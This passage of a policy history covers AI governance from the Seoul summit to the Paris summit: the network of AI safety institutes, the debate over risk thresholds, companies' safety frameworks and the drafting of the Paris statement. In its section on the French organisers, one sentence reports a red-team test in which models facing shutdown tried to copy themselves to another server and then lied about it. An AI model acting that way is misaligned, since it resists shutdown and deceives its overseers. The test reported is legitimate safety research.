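An AI safety institute is a government body that studies and tests advanced models. The UK and the United States had announced the first two at Bletchley, and by May 2024 several other governments had or were planning one. The leaders' annex contained no goals or timetable for cooperation among the institutes, but the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* presented the "shared ambition" as a settled agreement.

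In this case, later events bore out the press release. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched the network at the summit, and its members first met in San Francisco that November. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), Germany and Italy were not among the founders although they had signed the annex, while Kenya was a founder without having signed. The other nine members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. In their mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), the members said that they were building on the Seoul annex. They had completed a first joint testing exercise, and the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in a fact sheet more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, meaning AI-generated text, images and sound.

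In December 2025, the members dropped "safety" from the group's name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. All ten members remained, and the AI Security Institute (2026), as the British body is now called, describes continuing joint work on how to evaluate models.

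So one of the most heavily hedged passages from Seoul led to a working institution, while the more specific promise on thresholds stalled. The wording mattered less than the fact that Raimondo sponsored the network, several governments had already decided to fund institutes, and they could cooperate without agreeing on a limit.

### What became of the thresholds

At least three bodies took up the threshold question after Seoul. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, did the most systematic work, running a public consultation and an expert survey with outside researchers between August and October 2024. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Of the 379 experts invited, 166 took part and rated up to 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

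The experts agreed on many points of process. They wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify (an average of 1.56), and they opposed letting AI companies set them alone (−1.43). They preferred panels that included governments, companies, academics and affected people (1.08). They worried about conflicts of interest (1.54), since a company might underestimate a risk to stay below a threshold. They agreed less strongly that a company should pause if its model crossed a capability threshold and the company lacked adequate safeguards (0.83).

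The survey respondents did not supply the thresholds. Most agreed that nobody yet knew which safeguards would be adequate for which capabilities (1.13), and they disagreed about how to justify any particular limit. Some doubted that thresholds were a suitable tool at all. The survey may have understated these doubts, because it included no question on whether thresholds were appropriate, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that its questions may have implied that they were.

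On 20 November 2024, the network of institutes published a *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, which the EU's AI Office had coordinated with the UK, according to the European Commission. The members listed six qualities of a good risk assessment, including transparency and reproducibility. They suggested comparing risks with "tolerance levels or thresholds" but did not propose any. Each member also kept the "flexibility" to adapt assessments to its own rules.

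Ilott and Leung of the UK's institute wrote that month that they were working with industry, academics and other governments to "flesh out specific thresholds". They also said the Seoul signatories had agreed that models "should not exhibit" certain capabilities without mitigations, which is closer to a red line than the ministers' wording. In *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit*, the think tank CFG urged the Seoul signatories to agree on concrete steps in Paris.

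On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, the OECD and the UK institute held a two-hour session on thresholds. The ministers had planned to have proposals by then, but the experts were still debating whether thresholds were a sound idea. The programme, the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), describes an ongoing conversation about whether thresholds "could be a useful way" to express a shared understanding of risk, and the first panel was called "Why (or why not) thresholds?"

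The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recounts the discussion. Speakers compared AI with aviation, where the US regulator accepts at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Several thought that AI could not have such a figure yet, because the systems are new, keep changing and have many uses, and there are few past accidents. Others replied that the nuclear industry had also been new when it began to discuss thresholds. The session left questions open, including what to do when a model crosses a threshold.

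The Seoul signatories had published no agreed proposal by the time of the Paris summit, and the Paris statement contains no thresholds. Officials may have exchanged papers in private, which would technically satisfy a promise to develop proposals "for consideration". But in results published in August 2025, Schuett and colleagues still found it "unclear what specific thresholds would be appropriate".

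Later evidence from the UK suggests that the difficulty in setting thresholds lay in who was responsible for them as well as in the science. In January 2026, a member of parliament asked about thresholds at which AI assistance with weapons of mass destruction would trigger government action. The science and technology department, which had co-hosted the ministers' session in Seoul, replied that it did not set thresholds of harm in that field and that four other parts of government, including the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence, were responsible for defining them (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

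The technical gap also remained in 2026, when *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* found that existing definitions, mostly the companies' own, were still largely qualitative. A phrase such as "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon identifies the right worry but is too imprecise to enforce consistently. The ministers' "meaningfully assist" has the same problem. Two governments could both find that a model raises an amateur's chance of success from 5% to 10%, yet disagree about whether that increase is meaningful.

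## The company commitments made at Seoul

Ministers at Seoul only planned to look for risk thresholds. On 21 May 2024, the day before they met, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had promised to put their thresholds in writing by the Paris summit. The companies' task was easier because each would set its own. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu AI from China. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) highlighted the signatures from China and the United Arab Emirates.

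### What the companies promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the full text of the commitments. The text has eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes: managing risk, accountability and transparency. The companies "undertake" to follow them and to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks. They also say their approaches "may evolve" with the science, and promise to explain any change publicly. A company can therefore loosen its framework later without breaking the commitments, as long as it explains why.

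Under the first outcome, companies commit without qualification to assess a model's risks before they deploy it, but to assess risks before and during training only "as appropriate". That leaves a gap, because a model can be dangerous before release if somebody steals it or if it acts on its own inside the company. Companies also "should" consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", so a developer that lets nobody else test its models has not clearly broken the commitment.

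Each company will then set thresholds at which a severe risk, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The wording does not specify who decides this, but in practice the company does. The company "should" take input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", so it chooses whom to trust and whether to ask the government at all. The UK press release stated more firmly that companies "will take input". Companies should also explain how they set their thresholds and give examples of situations they would find intolerable.

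A threshold can rest on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use it. One company might set its threshold at a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and another at an estimated number of deaths per year. Both would comply, but an outsider would struggle to tell which threshold was stricter.

The companies also promise to explain how they plan to keep risks below the thresholds, for example by changing a model's behaviour or protecting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They promise to keep improving these methods and to add safeguards "as needed", but they do not say how well a safeguard must work to count as adequate.

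The strongest promise is in the fourth paragraph, the only place where the companies use the verb *commit*. "In the extreme", they "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. Governments promised nothing comparable at Bletchley or Seoul. But the company itself assesses whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead, and by then it may have spent a great deal of money on the model. The text also makes testing during training optional, so a company may not discover that a model is dangerous in time to stop developing it.

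The single paragraph on the second outcome, accountability, covers only companies' internal arrangements. Companies will assign roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources" and keep their own governance under review, with no outside body checking the result.

Under the third outcome, companies will publish how they carry out the commitments, unless publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company makes that judgment itself. Companies "should" still share what they withhold with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate". They will also explain "how, if at all" outsiders help to assess their risks, their frameworks and their adherence to those frameworks, so a company could meet this commitment by stating that no outsiders are involved.

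"As appropriate" occurs four times in the text, once to qualify testing during training and three times to limit the role of governments and other outsiders. The definition of frontier AI is another loophole, because it covers only models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. A company slightly behind the leaders could argue that most of the promises do not apply to its models yet, though it would still be committed to publishing a framework.

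### Where the ideas came from

The central idea came from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, recalls that METR formulated it in early 2023 with advisers including the researcher Paul Christiano. A company would identify the capabilities it was not yet prepared to handle safely and decide in advance what protection each required. If a model reached one of those capabilities before the protection was ready, the company would halt development. Painter, METR's policy director, sees an advantage in not having to settle how soon the danger will arrive. People who think it is far off or imaginary lose nothing if they are right, because the conditions for action will never be met.

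Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) write in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy, that the Seoul commitments drew inspiration from these three frameworks. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) notes that participants had also explored similar ideas at Bletchley and at the scientists' meeting in Beijing in March 2024.

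METR's early proposal had an escape clause that the Seoul text lacks. It let a company continue past its own limit if the company believed that AI risk was already intolerably high and that stopping would make things worse, for instance because developers in other countries had equally dangerous models. The company would then have to notify the authorities, call for government intervention and tell the public that the danger was real. The Seoul promise to halt has no exception for what competitors do, so on paper it is stricter than the proposal it came from. Companies could still write an exception into their own frameworks, and Painter says that some policies have such language.

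The other main source was the UK government's October 2023 guidance for companies, which described itself as a "potential menu" (UK government). The Seoul text strengthened the guidance's main options, including thresholds and a readiness to pause, by turning them into promises. But it dropped most of the detail on outside scrutiny. It says only that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it does not guarantee outside evaluators time or access before release. The companies also did not promise to justify a model's risks to the authorities before training it.

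A separate paragraph on "current best practices" has an American source. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023) includes the heading "Incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". The Seoul signatories promise the same thing in the same words, except that "Incent" becomes "incentivize". The Seoul text generally uses British spellings such as "organisations", so "incentivize" and "prioritize" in this paragraph are a small sign that someone pasted it in. The paragraph also includes commitments on security, reports on what models can do and labels for AI-generated images. The companies agree only to "work toward" exchanging information.

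### Who wrote the text

No public record names the drafters, and no earlier draft has surfaced to compare with the final text. Officials claimed credit for the commitments. The UK government announced that it and South Korea had "secured commitment" from the companies, and Ilott and Leung of the UK's AI Safety Institute wrote that "we secured commitments from 16 AI companies". The Carnegie Endowment, however, described the commitments as "industry-led efforts". Both accounts could be true if officials wrote the text around policies that the leading companies already had. The British spelling and the definition of frontier AI, which shares the phrase "match or exceed" with the Bletchley Declaration, suggest that the text was drafted in London.

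It is also unclear whether the companies negotiated the wording. They were free not to sign, so officials probably consulted at least the largest of them. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said in the UK press release that the company was "particularly glad" about the emphasis on refining approaches alongside the science, which is the subject of the clause that lets companies change their approach. Her remark shows that OpenAI liked the clause, but not whether the company asked for it.

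Outside specialists also had opportunities to contribute. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group then based in Oxford, had staff on secondment to the UK's science and technology department and to the AI Safety Institute during 2024. But the policy work on the commitments that GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes came after Seoul, when the group advised companies on how to fulfil them.

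### Precise steps, private limits

The company text is usually called more specific than the Ministerial Statement of the same week, but that is only half true.

| Question | Companies | Ministers |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | None named, only "severe risks" | Chemical and biological weapons; evading human oversight |
| Actor | Each signatory | Governments jointly, with no body in charge |
| Verb | "Will", and "commit" for the halt | "Plan to" |
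| Threshold | Each company sets its own | Still to be identified |
| Date | Paris summit, for published frameworks | Paris summit, for proposals to consider |
| Check and consequence | Publication, but no consequence | None |

The companies were specific about what they would do, but their text does not require a framework to cover the harms that ministers named in theirs, such as biological weapons or a model that deceives its overseers. A single text that obliged each company to set a threshold for those harms would have been much stronger.

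Companies could commit to precise steps more easily than governments could, partly because a developer controls its own models and can promise to test them, while a government can bind a developer only by passing a law. Three signatories also already had policies to build on. The companies also did not have to agree on a shared limit, which is where the governments' work stalled.

One objection is that this precision demanded little of companies. A company could comply with a threshold so high that no model would reach it for years, or so vague that nobody could tell whether one had. Later assessments support much of this objection. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) judged twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria. They concluded that vague commitments made it hard to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had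 kept its word, though they allowed that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found vague thresholds across all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

Four major developers had already agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had yet to give the UK's institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). When Computer Weekly asked the UK's science and technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough, it replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

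Some evidence suggests that the promises placed demands on companies. Painter reports that companies asked METR whether the security measures were commercially viable. One person told him that a startup of 30 people might have to stop its research and put everyone to work on security. In his experience, writing a framework also leads a company to hire more people for safety and security, because its leaders see that weak protection could one day delay a new model. METR helped invent these policies and advises companies on them, so Painter has seen the process closely but is not neutral.

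A company that publishes its limits exposes itself to criticism, because critics can quote them, but only if people read the documents. The forum post *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a reaction to the announcement, complained that people gave "almost no attention" to what the existing policies said or whether companies followed them. The Midas Project and SaferAI, the organisation behind the review by Stelling and colleagues, have since examined some of the companies' policies.

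The objection is therefore right about the limits, since the text barely constrains how much danger a company may accept. It is less convincing about the procedure, because writing down a threshold, a response and a reason takes work and invites criticism, and several signatories never did it.

### Who met the deadline

Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, bringing the number of signatories to twenty. MLex (2025) spotted the additions in an update to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

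METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* is the most useful record of what followed. It is a running list of companies that have published frameworks for managing severe AI risks, though METR does not vouch for the frameworks' quality. The table combines the list as of early December 2025 with dates from other sources.

| Framework | Original signatories | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | None |
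| Published later in 2024 | Naver | Magic |
| Published by late March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | Nvidia |
| None by early December 2025 | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* dates Magic's policy to July 2024, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Naver's under 2024 and Amazon's under 2025. The remaining companies in the third row appear in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2025). Many companies published very late. In a talk around the time of the summit, Painter said that companies had been publishing frameworks over the previous two days and that he expected more the next morning.

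Five of the twenty companies, four of them original signatories, had clearly published in time. A list from late March cannot show whether all seven companies in the third row met the 10 February deadline or some were a few weeks late. It does show that the deadline worked on most of the original signatories, since the number with a framework rose from three at the time of Seoul to ten. Signatories that had not published by late March, about six weeks after the deadline, still had not done so in December 2025, when METR counted the same twelve companies.

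The Midas Project gave a harsher verdict on 19 February 2025. It checked whether each of the original sixteen companies had fulfilled every component of the promise, and found that ten had not. These included Meta and xAI, which are also among the ten of the sixteen that METR lists as having published a framework.

Two of the eight companies without a framework are borderline cases. IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counts neither as a policy on severe risks. Both companies had promised a framework, though they might answer that they do not build frontier models.

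*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories published a safety framework, but it counts eight missing frameworks overall, so the failure was not limited to China. MiniMax and 01.AI had signed only three days before the summit in France that served as the deadline, which was hardly realistic for them. Zhipu AI had nearly nine months, as did Mistral AI, which is based in France. In the UK press release from May 2024, Inflection AI's co-founder, Reid Hoffman, was quoted as looking forward to "discussing our safety framework alongside other companies" at the summit.

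Missing the deadline carried no penalty, which probably explains why companies missed it better than a lack of help does. The UK government has not updated its list of signatories since 7 February 2025, so the companies that published nothing are still on it. Companies did have help. METR was advising many of them, and GovAI gave some of them feedback on their drafts. In November 2024, GovAI and the UK's institute held a conference on the commitments for about 100 people from signatory companies, universities and civil society.

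## The Paris statement of February 2025, draft by draft

Nobody had the job of checking whether companies kept the promises they made at Seoul. An early draft of the Paris summit's closing statement would have given that job to governments, with the words "We committed to a clear monitoring of the progress achieved". In the text they adopted in February 2025, governments only "note" the companies' commitments. More of the drafting is public for Paris than for Bletchley or Seoul, so we can tell roughly when the monitoring pledge disappeared, but not who removed it.

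### Four versions of the statement

Only fragments of the earliest version are public. Two days after the summit, Hersey's *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* (2025) quoted the sentence on monitoring from a draft that the news service MLex had seen. Several sources gave the newsletter Transformer a draft dated 30 January, which its *Leaked* reproduces in full. On 7 February, officials in Brussels sent EU member states a further version, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The Prime Minister of Canada published the adopted text with the first list of signatories.

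| Passage | Early draft | 30 January | 7 February | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' Seoul commitments | "We committed to a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" | "we note the voluntary commitments" | As on 30 January | As on 30 January |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Probably a contributor to a new global forum | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Existing work on AI governance | Not public | "We take notes of efforts and discussions" | "We have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance" | As on 30 January |
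| Military uses of AI | Not public | Not mentioned | A footnote limits the statement to civil uses | Not mentioned |

Hersey's article gives no date for the early draft. That draft is probably the closing statement MLex had seen by 13 December 2024, when *Global AI governance consensus could be established by French summit* (Hersey, 2024) described its aims, but it could be a version from January. Either way, the word "note" was in the text by 30 January, eleven days before the summit opened.

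If the early draft was the December one, the change came within seven weeks. The two versions that EU member states saw earlier in January could narrow down the date, but neither has become public. The monitoring promise may have been dropped before Donald Trump took office on 20 January, so the new American administration may not be the cause.

The leaders' meeting changed almost nothing in the statement. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* calls the final version identical to the leaked draft. Apart from capital letters and a spelled-out abbreviation, the only difference is that "XX countries" became "over 100 countries". The final version even keeps the draft's language mistakes, with governments that "take notes" of other people's efforts and want to learn about the job market "though the creation of network of Observatories".

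The version of 7 February doesn't quite fit this sequence, because it contains a sentence about a mapping and a footnote on civil uses that don't appear in the text on the Canadian site. Both may have come from EU member states, since the Council of the European Union recorded that the Commission's final text took account of their comments. Either somebody reversed the changes in the last few days, or the EU was working from a separate copy. The member states had approved the statement on 6 February, so they seem to have endorsed a slightly different text from the one the signatories adopted.

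### From monitoring to noting

The early sentence was not a strong commitment by the standard of the six questions. In the wording MLex quoted, it named no monitoring body, set no date and attached no consequence. It did identify who was responsible ("we"), use a committing verb and include the beginnings of a check. That check would have found a problem at once, because several companies were about to miss their deadline.

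Leaders had also used the verb *note* for the same commitments at Seoul. On this point, the Paris statement is therefore weaker than its own early draft but no weaker than the Seoul text, so governments passed up an improvement rather than going back on something they had agreed.

The signatories did retreat from their earlier account of the danger. The word "risks" occurs once in the adopted statement, where they say they will keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", meaning roughly the spread of false or misleading content. They do not mention frontier AI, biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, or the risk thresholds that ministers had planned to propose by this date. "Safe" appears only in lists of desirable qualities, beside "inclusive", "ethical" and "trustworthy".

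The firmest wording in the Paris statement repeats earlier promises. Participants "reaffirmed their commitment" to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel, both under the United Nations. Governments had already promised these in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on technology, so the statement added no new duty.

Specialists who read the leaked draft criticised it harshly before the summit, while there was still time to revise it. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK's AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that it "says effectively nothing except for platitudes" and contained nothing concrete on research or government testing. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI called it "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Their criticism had no visible effect on the text.

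### How the safety institutes' network disappeared

Hersey also reported that the declaration no longer mentioned the work of the network of AI safety institutes, launched at Seoul. The December article gives a clue about how this happened. The summit was then expected to produce a new global forum on AI governance, with contributions from the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group that promotes responsible AI) and the safety institutes' network.

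The adopted statement includes no such forum. It also omits the Global Partnership, although nobody has suggested that governments objected to that organisation. The network may therefore have been dropped because the forum was, without any delegation objecting to safety institutes themselves.

This explanation is only partly satisfying. The statement lists nine other institutions and initiatives that deal with AI, from UNESCO's recommendation on ethics to the African Union's strategy, and could easily have included the network. Most of the network's members signed the statement, and France was itself a member. There is no public record of any of them pushing for a mention, and the omission did the network no obvious damage.

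### The working group and its unpublished review

The "mapping" in the 7 February version almost certainly refers to the work of a group that had been preparing the governance part of the summit. Abhishek Singh of India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology and Henri Verdier, France's ambassador for digital affairs, co-chaired the group. According to their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations had met for seven months.

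The group tried to agree on what needed governing before anyone designed rules. It mapped the issues to find overlaps and gaps in existing efforts. Members agreed from the outset that "governance" could mean codes of conduct, voluntary commitments or shared standards as well as regulation. The map covered familiar principles, including human rights, transparency, safety and accountability, and newer concerns such as linguistic diversity, market structure and the future of work.

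The group made less progress on harder questions. Singh and Verdier described its discussions on making countries' standards and policies compatible as "inconclusive". They thought the world clearly needed an overall system of AI governance, but acknowledged that the group had not properly debated this.

The group then compiled a review of existing governance initiatives, based on what the organisations said about their own work. The rapporteurs decided not to publish it because they had "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to verify" those statements. They gave it to the group's members, the organisations concerned and the officials carrying out the Global Digital Compact.

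That reason is reasonable, and it would also have applied to monitoring the Seoul commitments, since companies' safety frameworks are self-descriptions too. A serious promise to monitor would have required staff, access to information and a mandate to contradict companies. The working group had none of these, and the Paris statement did not create a body that would. No source connects the two decisions, so the difficulty of verification is only a possible reason for the change to "note".

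The co-chairs warned that a "frenetic race" could become a "race to the bottom" in which the world lost sight of safety and human dignity. The statement that governments adopted has no equivalent sentence.

### What the French organisers wanted

France had chosen its themes well before the 30 January draft. The Council of the European Union's *AI Action Summit* (2024), a French note to other EU governments dated 26 November, lists the risks French officials had in mind: misinformation, discrimination caused by bias, threats to citizens' rights, malicious use, lack of transparency and a widening digital divide. "Malicious use" might include biological weapons, but nothing in the list covers a system that escapes human control.

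The note also proposed three main results: a platform to help more countries build AI, better information and standards on AI's environmental effects, and clearer global governance. All three are recognisable in the adopted statement. The note dates from after Trump's election win but almost two months before he took office, so it is good evidence that the host itself chose to play down catastrophic risk, regardless of what Washington asked for later.

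Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy, led the preparations. She had a doctorate in AI and was a former head of the mobile operators' trade association. Transformer wrote that she had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them. Her remarks in a magazine interview before the summit were somewhat narrower. Asked about AI escaping human control, she said there was no evidence of that risk "today". The science fiction comment was about the mood in late 2023, when ChatGPT was new and the UK held its summit.

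The narrower version is easier to defend, but it was already open to challenge. In December 2024, the testing organisation Apollo Research had reported that leading models facing shutdown in a fictional scenario sometimes tried to copy themselves to another server and then lied about it. A staged test does not prove that a model would behave this way in ordinary use, but it is some evidence.

At the summit the organisers dropped the qualifications. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had hoped after Bletchley for concrete work on standards. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, he recalled that the opening address invited delegates to dismiss existential risk as science fiction. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet reported in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction".

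Bouverot said in her interview that companies had already made quite a lot of commitments and that Paris would concentrate on making the existing ones fit together. This does not explain why the monitoring promise was dropped, since an organiser with that aim might have been expected to welcome a sentence about following up old promises. The French government did not reply when Transformer asked about the draft.

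### The case for a broader agenda

Some commentators saw merit in the change of subject. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Paris AI Summit* called it a "welcome shift" from existential threats to sustainability, human rights, inclusivity and the future of work. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris* argued that "AI safety" had become a confusing label because officials used it for ordinary problems such as cybersecurity and disinformation, while many listeners understood it to mean preventing human extinction. Torchio (2025), in *The Paris Summit*, regretted the lack of safety commitments but called France's broader ambitions "commendable".

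Most governments do not oversee a frontier AI developer. A minister from Senegal or Cambodia can do little about how a company in California tests its models, but has to worry about whether local people can afford AI, which jobs it will replace and whether a few foreign firms will control the market. Energy matters even to countries that only host data centres. Of the 58 countries on the first list of Paris signatories, 36 were not among the original 28 at Bletchley.

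The broader agenda also drew far more people. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, the UK had capped its meeting at 100 people from about 30 countries, while France brought together more than 1,000 from over 100 countries. CSIS thought this made consensus much harder to reach.

But governments promised little on the broader agenda either. On access, they announced the public-interest AI platform that Italy had found too short on details. On labour, they said they "recognize the need" to learn more, through a network of observatories. On energy, they noted that they had discussed the subject and welcomed another observatory, with the International Energy Agency. They included avoiding market concentration in a list of priorities but set out no action on it.

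Nick Moës of The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, called the energy observatory an "important step forward". Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, credited the summit for its work on sustainable AI. But she told Computer Weekly that the statement "fails to build on" earlier safety commitments and offers no tools to hold technology companies accountable for harm.

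So the organisers were right that these subjects deserved a summit, but that does not explain why severe risk was dropped. Nine months earlier in Seoul, ministers from rich and developing countries had addressed biological weapons, inclusion and energy-efficient chips in one text.

### The safety report in a side room

Governments at Bletchley had commissioned an international review of the science of AI risk, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. Around a hundred experts contributed to its first full report, the International AI Safety Report, which came out shortly before the Paris summit, in time for governments to use it. The Paris statement names "science" as one of its three main principles but never mentions the report.

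The programme treated the report in much the same way. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that it was discussed in a back room, and Transformer described a side event held while company executives spoke on the main stage. CSIS called Bengio "omnipresent" at events on the margins of the summit, some of them about loss of control. Bengio told Axios (*"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*, 2025) that the science required leaders to take major risks much more seriously, and that "the summit missed this opportunity".

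Campos and Touzet reported that the official programme also left out any follow-up with the Seoul signatories on their safety frameworks. Some organisations hastily arranged presentations in hotels around Paris instead, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh. According to CSIS, no company presented its framework at the summit, and companies used the stage to talk about innovation and new products. The omission from the programme suggests that the change to "note" was more than a matter of style, since the organisers could still have made room to review what the companies had done.

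These accounts come mostly from people who work on AI safety and were disappointed, and "back room" is their phrase. Still, several of them independently describe the same arrangement, and anyone can confirm the omission by reading the adopted text.

### What the United States wanted removed

The United States did not sign and, as the Law Gazette noted, declined to give its reasons. The available accounts of its objections come from journalists and people close to the talks.

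Accounts of the objections to the statement overlap but don't fully match. According to *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, a report in The Times, the Americans had pushed to remove language about "inclusive" and "sustainable" AI and about international frameworks. In *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, an official from a signatory country who was present at the talks told the Financial Times that the language on multilateralism had put the Americans off. DGA Group's *Paris AI Action Summit Nationalism Beats Out Multilateralism* (2025), a consultancy's analysis, mentions reported objections to wording on AI's environmental impact and the United Nations.

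Ó hÉigeartaigh, citing The Times, wrote that the United States had also demanded that the statement not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. Torchio lists the same three objections without giving a source, so both accounts may come from the same report.

| Reported American objection | In the 30 January draft | In the adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| "Inclusive" and "sustainable" AI | Yes | Yes |
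| AI's environmental impact | Yes | Yes |
| A role for the United Nations | Yes | Yes |
| International coordination of AI governance | Yes | Yes |
| Existential risk | No | No |

The French organisers kept every phrase that the Americans reportedly disliked, and the United States did not sign. The only American demand that matches the final statement concerns existential risk, which no known draft mentions. The United States may have helped to keep it out, perhaps in January, but France's November note suggests that the organisers needed little persuasion. There is no evidence that an American delegate removed the promise to monitor companies or the reference to the safety institutes.

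Vice President JD Vance explained the administration's general attitude in a speech to the summit. He said, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", and spoke instead about opportunity. He argued that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and complained about European rules on online content and privacy. The statement's text was already fixed when he spoke, though the speech suggests that Washington would have resisted new safety language.

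### Why the UK refused

The British refusal was more surprising, since the UK had started the summit series. A government spokesperson said that the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The UK did sign separate agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity. That July, the minister Twycross (2025) repeated the explanation almost word for word in answer to a question from a member of the House of Lords.

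The UK's explanation is plausible on national security, since the Paris statement leaves out the cyber and weapons risks that the earlier texts named. A few days after the summit, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which fits the same priority. Its complaint about global governance is harder to accept, because the Bletchley Declaration, issued at a summit the UK hosted, was hardly clearer on that subject.

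Others offered less flattering explanations. A person close to the British government told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive", which is nearly the opposite of the official complaint. heise online's *AI summit in Paris* mentions reports that the UK saw little sense in a declaration without the leading AI power and did not want to oppose Washington. Before the summit, Bradley had said that the UK should strongly consider declining to sign if the Americans did.

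Downing Street denied following the United States. "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest", a spokesperson said, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement* reports that Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said on the Monday that the UK "was in negotiations" and engaging fully with the French. On the Tuesday the prime minister's spokesperson claimed not to know the American reasons or position. That is hard to believe, because the American objections were already public.

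Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement the British government disagreed with. His remark is consistent with the official reason, which concerned what the statement left out. But no British proposal for stronger wording is public, and a government that objected mainly to an omission would have had good reason to publish one. The UK may well have had both a real complaint about security and a wish not to stand apart from Washington.

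Other delegations left even less evidence. The Austrian Parliament's register entry for the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that Austria submitted written comments on 31 January, but not what they were. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that several other countries from the Bletchley process also refused to sign. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, are missing from the first list of signatories. None is on record explaining why, and Macron said that countries could still add their names later.

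### China and India

China signed the statement, having signed none of the three government texts at Seoul. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing said China was willing to work with others to "promote development, safeguard security, and share achievements" in AI, according to eWeek's *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit*. The statement contained little that China might have resisted, and its support for the UN and developing countries matched positions China had taken since 2023.

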